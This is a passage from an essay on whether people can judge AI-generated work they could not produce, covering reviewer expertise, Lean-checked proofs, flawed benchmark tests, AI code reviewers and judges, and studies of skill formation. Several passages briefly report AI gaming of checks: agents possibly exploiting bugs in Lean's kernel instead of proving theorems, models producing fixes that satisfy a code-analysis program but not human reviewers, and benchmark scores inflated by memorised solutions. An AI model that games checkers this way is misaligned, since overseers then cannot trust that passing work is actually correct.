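People can learn to judge work they can't produce. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins's long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves taught him to discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. He told Physics World that managers and peer reviewers depend on this kind of knowledge, called interactional expertise, whenever they have to make decisions about areas where they have no training. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* describes a related category in Collins and Evans's scheme, *technical connoisseurship*, with the example of an art critic who is not an artist.

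However, passing for an expert in conversation is different from finding a fault. A sociologist steeped in gravitational-wave physics might well notice that a paper omits a control everyone in the field would demand, but could not find a missing factor of two in the equations. People can therefore judge work they can't produce, but they will miss some defects, often those that only someone who can redo the calculation would see.

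Such critics are also less common than the example suggests. In *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, Collins writes that few social roles allow people to become interactional experts without contributing to the practice. Most people learn to talk about a craft by taking part in it. The typical reviewer of code or legal memos once wrote them, but that doesn't settle whether reviewers must keep writing them to remain good judges.

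### Managers who find the missing plan but not the wrong formula

Managers in Atlassian's experiment found the gap in the helpdesk proposal about as often in the polished version as in the rough one. Suppose that the proposal also predicted savings. The helpdesk handles 1,200 requests a month at a cost of $15 each, and the website should eliminate 30% of them. The saving over a year should be:

12 × 1,200 × 0.30 × $15 = $64,800

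But the spreadsheet behind the draft takes 30% off the *remaining* requests every month. By the twelfth month the forecast is down to about 17 requests, and the year's saving is roughly $175,000. A manager who has seen several internal websites fail for lack of visitors will ask how employees will hear about this one but may never open the spreadsheet, while an analyst may find the formula in minutes and never wonder whether anyone will visit the site.

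Both are experts, and both would approve a flawed proposal if they reviewed it alone. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for this pattern, in which a professional is skilled at some of the tasks in a job but not at others. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when participants reviewed work without AI. Designers questioned the purpose and the visuals, product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, and data scientists and engineers started with the method.

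The manager can still use what they know to question the formula's result without reading the spreadsheet. All the requests together cost 12 × 1,200 × $15 = $216,000 a year, so the draft implies that a website will eliminate four fifths of the helpdesk's cost. But the manager will make this comparison only if they think the savings need checking, and people often treat figures from outside their own field as settled.

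When reviewers approve work without stating what they checked, other people can't see these gaps. If a manager signs the proposal, the finance department may assume that somebody has verified the savings. Separate approvals like Google's are one way to avoid this, provided each reviewer is competent to give theirs.

### Work beyond the reviewer's own level

AI also lets people produce work they could not have produced alone, which they then have to approve. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they could not do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 developers whose answers they analysed, 24.2% (about 80) described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One had built deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put new code into service, but had previously lacked the skills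 to do so. Another used to work only on the part of a system that users don't see, and now worked on all of it.

Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish skill, the ability to do the work, from judgement, the ability to tell whether it is right. A human expert who helps a colleague usually brings both. AI can supply skill beyond what it can reliably judge, so the developer has to provide the judgement in the areas where they have least of it. They use the term *hollow orchestrator* for a developer who still approves work but can no longer follow it.

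The survey does not show how many of the 80 are in that position, because it asked what people could now do, not whether they could tell if they had done it well. The category also includes people who were managing more projects at once or writing clearer English, and someone can easily recognise a clear sentence they would have struggled to write. Only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers invited responded, all from one company whose staff use AI heavily.

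Collins and Evans's scheme helps explain the risk. They call a specialist's judgment of a less expert person's work *downward discrimination*. People without specialist knowledge rely on *ubiquitous discrimination*, which anyone can use. They consider whether the expert seems confident and whether the expert's remarks are consistent. In AI-generated work, confidence and consistency are little more than surface polish.

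Sometimes the AI is better than an expert reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in Chandra and colleagues' tests, solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, all the disputed answers proved right.

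A little arithmetic shows why this will happen more often as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer works out the answer independently and gets it wrong with probability *r*, while the AI gets it wrong with probability *a*. Leaving aside cases in which both are wrong, the chance that a disagreement is the reviewer's fault is:

P(reviewer wrong | they disagree) = *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

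If the reviewer errs 6% of the time and the AI errs 2% of the time, the reviewer is wrong in about three disagreements out of four. A reviewer who always overrode the AI would introduce three errors for every one removed. Disagreement is still valuable because it shows where someone has made a mistake, even though it doesn't show who made it.

The physicists could find out because each problem had a definite answer that nobody could guess, they had already solved it themselves, and they knew the subject well enough to recognise their own error when they looked again. A developer approving a deployment pipeline in an unfamiliar technology has no solution of their own to compare it with. Even the physicists would have had no reason to look again if an agent had made the same mistake as they had, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty paper.

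### How much experience helps

The most direct evidence from everyday professional work comes from a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases, take an hour's break, and then edit AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had not. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced physician left it in.

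This fits the idea that experience protects reviewers, but the evidence is one error and six physicians. Even if experience made no difference, there was a one-in-six chance that the physician who missed the error would be the least experienced. The physicians had also written their own notes on every case beforehand, so they had recently seen that nobody had applied a splint. That may be why they did so much better than the primary care physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment, who missed two thirds of the planted errors. The errors and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

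Three other emergency physicians, who did not know which notes were which, then rated all the notes from 1 to 5:

| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The physicians may have cut details that the raters valued, or they may have replaced some correct statements with wrong ones, as the formula above predicts for a reviewer who errs more often than the AI. The differences are small, and the raters agreed only loosely about correctness. The gaps in completeness and correctness were also no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a draft. Still,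 there is no sign that the edits improved the drafts' overall completeness or correctness, even though most of the physicians caught the one serious invention.

The audit also found six omissions in the drafts. The physicians had left out the same item in 58% of the notes they wrote by hand for those cases. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were unimportant. The omissions might equally reflect a shared blind spot, since a physician who would not have included a detail is unlikely to notice that the AI left it out.

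Experts with much deeper knowledge of a question gave firmer verdicts. In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the researchers who rejected both of the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. One gave a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and both were confident. One objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful methods and concluded that no method could work. The human experts could tell which faults were fatal, while AI reviewers raised many of the same faults but gave them about as much weight as minor complaints. The agents responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats.

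That ability to weigh faults may be one of the most useful things experience provides, but two papers and two reviewers can't establish it. The researchers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Both papers were also poor, so the reviews can't show whether experts can tell good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, and the same could be true of the human reviewers.

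Ma and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Among the people who built a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices failed to notice that theirs had the leakage flaw, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts understood their own analyses better on average, scoring 51% on questions about them against the novices' 22%, but three of the eight experts tested scored zero. Those three had left most of the work to the agent, so their expertise did not help them understand it. One of them gave it to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

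The measure of expertise may have been too broad, since participants rated their own experience across seven areas, including visualisation and communication. Only two of the 20 participants recognised or deliberately avoided the leakage, and both were among the study's five data scientists. If job made no difference, the chance of both being data scientists would be about 5%. The sample was small and the comparison was unplanned, so this is only a hint that a reviewer needs knowledge of the particular way the work fails.

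*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan et al., 2026), which surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 more at work, gives some support to that view. It found that whether developers understood AI-generated code depended on whether they had written part of it or it followed their team's conventions. Seniority did not predict understanding. All but one of the 116 had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and those who reported reading more carefully also reported fewer such cases. These are self-reports, and careful readers may work on easier code. But the findings fit the example of the invoice function, where a junior developer who built the checkout page knows how the shop stores discounts and a principal engineer from another team would have to look it up.

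## When checking is easier than making, and what machines can check

Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can still check a finished one in a couple of minutes. They only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. A computer can do this instantly. If most AI-generated work could be checked this way, reviewers would need much less of the expertise that catches a missing question about pregnancy or a discount in the wrong units.

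The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Checking work is often easier than making it.
2. A machine can do the checking if it has a complete specification, a cheap test and a trustworthy checker.
3. Most of the work that people give to AI meets these conditions, or soon could.
4. People will therefore seldom need evaluative expertise.

A specification is complete if any work that satisfies it is good enough to use. A test is easy if it takes much less effort than doing the work again. A checker is trustworthy if it rarely passes work that breaks the specification, even when whoever made the work was trying to get past it.

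The first premise is true of many tasks, but not of every question about them. A checker can confirm that a grid solves a sudoku by looking at 27 groups of nine digits. Confirming that it is the only solution requires ruling out all the others, which can take as much work as solving the puzzle. Similarly, it is easier to confirm that a memo mentions a risk than to confirm that it leaves none out.

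The third premise is the main weakness, because tasks differ so much:

| | Complete specification? | Cheap test? | Trustworthy checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes, the rules and the clues | Yes | Yes, a few lines of code |
| Formal proof | Yes, once experts agree on the statement | Yes, a computer checks each step | Yes, especially if several independent programs agree |
| Code change | Partly, since tests cover only some of what the project needs | Usually, a few minutes of computing | Partly |
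| Strategy memo | No | No, the company would have to take the advice and wait | No |

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A *formal proof* spells out every step of an argument in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks whether each step follows from the rules. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports, it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct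 on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

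Surface polish such as comments, layout and tone can't influence this kind of check, because the kernel tests only whether each step follows from the rules. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, it matters that a proof exists, but its contents hardly matter. Nobody had to understand the 17 million lines to know that the hypothesis is true.

Proofs in prose are much harder to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of that theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had none. But Lean code alone doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.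 When AI has written the code, someone must first run tests like the four above, and according to the post, nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

The checker must also be reliable, which became harder to ensure in 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people began to worry that an agent asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he built a safer checker. Claude wrote most of it under his close supervision, along with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that runs the checker could still cause a mistake, so Breitner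 made a second version in another programming language, and the Riemann proof passed both.

The first of the four grounds still depended on people. No program can check that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Mathlib's version amounts to this:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The clause about negative even numbers excludes zeros that mathematicians have long known about. Without it, the statement would be false, so nobody could prove it. Adding a condition that no number can meet would be a more dangerous mistake, because the statement would then be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

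Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state Alpöge's results, which also cover relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. In two of the statements, changing "greater than 0" to "greater than or equal to 0" would make the statement false by including zeros that are not on the line. A reader has to know where the zeros are to catch this error.

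People therefore had to read about one line in every 800,000, which strongly supports the optimistic argument, but the conditions were unusually good. Mathematicians had discussed the conjecture for 167 years, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. A manager who asks for a billing system or a market report has no comparable statement to check the result against.

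Checking the proof also didn't explain it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks, found no error, and then began an AI-assisted guide for human readers. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

### Tests as incomplete specifications

Programmers can prove things about software too, but this used to take too much work for most projects. Langley cites seL4, a small operating-system core whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. With AI, such proofs could take little work.

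Cheap proofs would not have saved the online shop that stores a 15 percent discount as 0.15. Suppose an agent proves that, for every possible order, `invoice_total` returns

subtotal − subtotal × discount / 100

apart from rounding. The proof would be valid, and the shop would still overcharge its customers. The useful theorem is that the checkout page charges the right amount, and nobody can state it without knowing how the shop stores discounts. The developer behind Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) wrote a complete web application in Lean but proved only a few things about it. Ordinary test suites defined what the application had to do.

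Tests are weaker than proofs because they try only some inputs. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Programmers who know where such code tends to fail can do much better than random testing. But more tests don't help if they are based on the same mistake as the code. The agent that wrote `invoice_total` could add a thousand tests with discounts written as 15 or 20, and all of them would pass.

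Tests can also reject good code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI developers long used to compare their models. A model reads a problem report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. Three software engineers examined each problem to make sure it was fair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because one of its models did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

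- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests demanded extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The audited problems were not a random sample, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. If the best system's score of 97%, which Kadam reports, covers all 500 problems, that system failed at most 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Memory is a likely explanation, because OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions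 or problem descriptions. A model might therefore know the required name without being told, and a near-perfect score may be weaker evidence of programming ability than it seems.

Even fair tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about. Code can pass and still duplicate existing functions, make unrequested changes, or be so awkward that the next programmer breaks it. The FrontierCode benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than twenty open-source developers set tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders mark each change against a weighted list of criteria and give it zero if it fails an essential one.

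Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. The FrontierCode tasks are also harder, so the gap between 97% and 49.1% doesn't measure how much passing code is unfit to merge. If version 2.0 keeps the earlier scoring, 49.1% is an average mark, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

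FrontierCode is good evidence that machines can apply a much fuller specification than a test suite. But the forty hours of work this requires is far longer than most reviewers would spend reading one change, so the effort makes sense only if many people reuse the result, as they do with a benchmark. For a single change, having someone who knows the project read it takes less work.

Another problem with relying on one automatic measure is that AI systems learn to satisfy it. In Kadam's review, some techniques produced fixes that satisfied a code-analysis program but not human reviewers, and some training methods led models to write trivial code. When Kadam had models revise their code repeatedly in response to such a program, the program reported fewer problems, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model.

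### AI models as code reviewers

An AI reviewer might fill some of these gaps, because it can read the request and the surrounding code instead of running a fixed list of tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 code changes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. By stricter tests, and after the researchers had rechecked every verdict, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort. It could run the code and write its own tests, but it could not see the stricter ones. The reviews were cheap, averaging at most about 12 cents each.

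The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and its effort, and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. The best reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort. If 17% of incoming changes are wrong, about 9% of the changes it accepts will be wrong. That makes it useful for 12 cents, but far from a substitute for review.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the defect that the stricter test checked for but treated it as unimportant. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study of research agents also identified serious faults but gave them too little weight.

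The reviewer may sometimes have been right. An AI model compared the requests with the failing tests and classified 32 of the 55 wrong changes as cases where the request did not require what the test checked. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the other 23, or 35%. The true rate is uncertain because the model made the comparison only after the results were in, and no person has confirmed it. The disagreement is mostly about what the project needed, which more computing can't settle if nobody has written those needs down.

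Opus also seemed to rely on memory. From the problem descriptions alone, it could reproduce 67% of the new lines in the official solutions. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes when it could recall the whole solution and 31% when it could recall only part. Perhaps it approved changes that resembled the memorized solution, though those problems may have been harder to review.

A second experiment tested whether one company's model should review another's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used 116 programming-contest problems, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The reviewing model read the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and then submitted a final program. These are the shares of problems solved:

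| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five that worked, while GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. A net loss is expected when the reviewer errs more often than the writer, but the set-up made it worse. The reviewer had to submit a complete program every time, which made it more likely to rewrite correct code. A reviewer that could only comment would do less damage. No combination beat Claude working alone, so on these problems review was worthwhile only when the weaker model had written the draft.

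Experiments like these leave out the people who work alongside AI reviewers. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects across three periods: before AI reviewers based on language models, after the first of them arrived, and after AI agents began to review as well. Between the first and last periods, the time to a decision fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted agents rapidly and by 2.5 days in those that adopted AI gradually. It barely changed in projects that had adopted the earlier AI reviewers heavily.

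To judge quality, Zhong and colleagues looked for "review smells", which are warning signs such as a very large change or a missing description. Between 78% and 94% of pull requests with AI reviewers had at least one, compared with 69% to 76% of those that only people reviewed. Most of the difference came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will always have that smell. Zhong and colleagues did not count the defects that got through, so their results can't show whether AI made the reviews worse at catching them.

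It does suggest how people's part in review is changing. When an agent began the review or several agents took part, an agent usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and then a person added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was accepted. That person was assessing whether the change looked plausible, which is the hardest thing to judge when work has surface polish.

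### AI models as judges of prose

A literature review summarises the research on a topic and points out what is still unknown. It has no test suite, so developers who want to compare AI-written reviews cheaply often ask another AI model to judge them. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works. They recruited 105 people who had written papers on AI, matched them to topics they knew, and showed them pairs of drafts without revealing who or what had written each. The experts made about 3,000 comparisons. An AI model, Qwen3, then judged 500 of the same pairs.

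The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| | Experts' rating | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts' ratings imply that a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time, while the AI judge's ratings imply that it would win about once in 280,000 comparisons. The second figure isn't a reliable estimate, since it comes from only 500 pairs, but the two rankings clearly differ on human work.

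Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to surface polish. They think the judge gave high scores for fluent, well-formatted, model-like writing, whereas the experts cared most about whether a draft organised the field in an illuminating way. This explanation is plausible and fits the result of Karp and colleagues' legal exam, in which the AI examiner gave near-full marks for legal reasoning that the human jury marked at zero. But Zhao and colleagues did not vary the style while holding the content constant, so length or some other feature may have mattered more. The judge also rated human drafts above those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its scores did not favour all AI writing.

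A second AI judge would not have exposed the problem. On overall usefulness, two AI models agreed with each other 75% of the time, while Qwen3 agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Several AI models may therefore all approve a flawed report because they share the same weakness. Experts aren't a perfect standard either, since they agreed with one another 86% of the time about overall usefulness but only 56% of the time about which draft supported its claims better.

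When the researchers showed the judge similar comparisons that experts had already decided, together with research gaps taken from human drafts, the correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792. Some of the gain may have come from teaching it to recognise points that human authors tend to make. This is still one of the better results for the optimistic argument, because a fairly small amount of expert judgment made a cheap checker much more reliable. The expertise was necessary, but a few people could supply it for many later reviews.

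### The judgments left to people

Machines can do much of the checking, and sometimes nearly all of it. People are still needed, mainly to say what the work is for, decide which faults matter, and judge advice that nobody can test in time.

Whether those are the hard parts depends on the task. With the Riemann hypothesis, the machine did by far the harder part. Many mathematicians have the expertise to state the conjecture correctly, but none had managed to prove it. With the shop's invoices, though, the arithmetic is easy for a person or a machine, and the only difficulty is knowing how the shop stores its discounts.

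Most business documents are more like the invoice. In the proposal for a helpdesk website, software could find the error in the predicted savings. An AI reviewer might well point out that there is no plan for getting employees to use the site, and would probably list a dozen other concerns. Someone still has to decide whether the missing plan is fatal or a detail to sort out later. The only way to find out whether the proposal works is to build the website and wait a year, and even then the number of requests might have changed for other reasons.

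Fewer people may therefore need to check each piece of work, as the optimistic argument holds, but those who remain will not need less expertise. Their job may also become harder to do well. If an AI reviewer cuts the share of faulty changes from 17% to 9%, the person who reads the rest will encounter faults about half as often, and all of them will be ones that both the tests and the AI reviewer missed.

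## Learners who never acquire the skill

Most of today's reviewers learned their skills by doing the work themselves. If AI does the tasks that used to train beginners, those beginners may never learn enough to review its output.

### Four problems called skill erosion

The phrase "skill erosion" covers four problems that need different tests and different remedies:

| Problem | What has happened | What would reveal it |
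|---|---|---|
| *Failure to learn* | A person never acquired a skill, because AI did the work that would have taught it | Beginners practise with or without AI, and those who used it do worse on a later test without it |
| *Skill loss* | A skill the person once had has declined | The same person does worse without AI than before they came to rely on it |
| *Withheld effort* | The person has the skill but doesn't use it | Performance recovers when there is a good reason to try |
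| *Comprehension debt* | A team doesn't understand its own code or documents | Its members can't answer questions about their own work but do well on similar work from elsewhere |

Suppose a developer approves the online shop's invoice function without noticing that the discount is in the wrong units. The developer may never have learned that billing code often fails on units, or may have learned it years ago and forgotten. They may know it but not have checked. Or they may be an excellent programmer who doesn't know how this shop stores discounts, because an agent wrote that part too. A course on billing code would help with the first two problems but not the others.

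In medicine, failure to learn is called "never-skilling" and skill loss is called "deskilling". Comprehension debt differs from both because it concerns a single system. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they lose track of what their code is supposed to do more often when working with AI. They also read less documentation, step through code less often and discuss problems with colleagues less. These activities teach people about programming in general as well as the code they are working on, so developers who do less of them can easily build up comprehension debt and fail to learn at the same time.

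### An hour with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on learning with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one task while it waits for another. All of them could search the web. A random half also had an AI assistant, GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz on the library without AI.

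Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, reported that the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the others' average was probably closer to 65%. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since all its users completed the second program, while four of the 26 participants without AI ran out of time.

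The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug from their own mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. Participants learned a central idea of the library from some of these errors. `trio.sleep(1)` on its own only prepares a one-second pause, and the program pauses only if the line reads `await trio.sleep(1)`. Without `await`, the program prints a warning and continues without pausing. A programmer who has spent five minutes hunting for a missing `await` will probably look for one in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, though, so the finding about debugging is less secure than the overall gap.

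The result fits failure to learn better than the other three problems. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose, and the quiz covered the library's concepts, not just their own programs. Withheld effort is harder to rule out, because everyone received $150 whatever their score, and people who had just relied on an assistant instead of thinking the task through may have tried less hard on the quiz. Paying for correct answers would have helped settle this.

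### What the patterns of use can show

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
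| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the programmers without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. These scores don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

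The researchers randomised only who had the assistant, and participants chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends keeping evidence from the random assignment separate from evidence about those choices. Curious or able programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and they might have done well on the quiz anyway. Suppose that without AI the twelve high scorers would have averaged 85% and the twelve low scorers 45%. Their combined average would then have been 65%, the same as the group without AI, and the assistant would have lowered the high scorers' average by 16 points and the low scorers' by 12. Cause and effect may also be reversed in the bottom row, since people who are lost ask for more repairs. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link.

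In one comparison, AI users who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, which suggests that physical effort isn't what matters for learning.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger group on simpler tasks. In three experiments, adults recruited online practised fractions or reading comprehension for about ten minutes. About half were randomly assigned GPT-5 as an assistant, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

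| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone with AI who couldn't do fractions could solve enough by copying the assistant's answers, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. When the researchers screened people with a pretest instead, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

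Skipping measures withheld effort, because participants lost nothing by guessing. If people would have solved the problems they skipped as often as the ones they attempted, the three gaps would shrink to about 12, 4 and 7 points. So giving up seems to explain only part of the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder than before once people have had instant answers. The participants mostly knew fractions already and took the final test straight away, so the experiments are better evidence of how people behave just after losing help than of whether they learn a new skill.

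They also show that comparing people by how they used AI can be misleading. In the second experiment, people who said they had used AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%. The comparison group, which had no assistant, solved 77%. Both of these last two groups had practised without AI's help, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more determined to begin with, which the short pretest had not picked up.

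### How much thinking the learner still does

Making people give up more to get help is one way to influence how they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve puzzles by putting six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. Midway through the session, some participants could give up a small or a larger number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The AI was always right. Everyone then solved more puzzles alone.

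In that last phase, the three groups were equally accurate. The group that had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group offered none and 87 for the group offered expensive help. The randomised part of the experiment shows at most a modest loss of speed. It may understate the effect of using AI, since 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did.

Wu and colleagues put more weight on another result. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces thinking, but participants decided for themselves how long to think, so the result has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's patterns. Managers also have reason to be cautious about judging skill from assisted work, because people's performance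 with help overestimated how well they would do without it.

This contrast is sharper among students. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) randomly assigned 55 computing students at the University of New South Wales to work on three introductory programming problems with either ChatGPT or a search engine without AI features.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine |
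|---|---|---|
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the problems | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

A teacher who marked only the programs would have wrongly ranked the ChatGPT users higher for recall. The gap in recall barely changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less from the start rather than forgotten faster.

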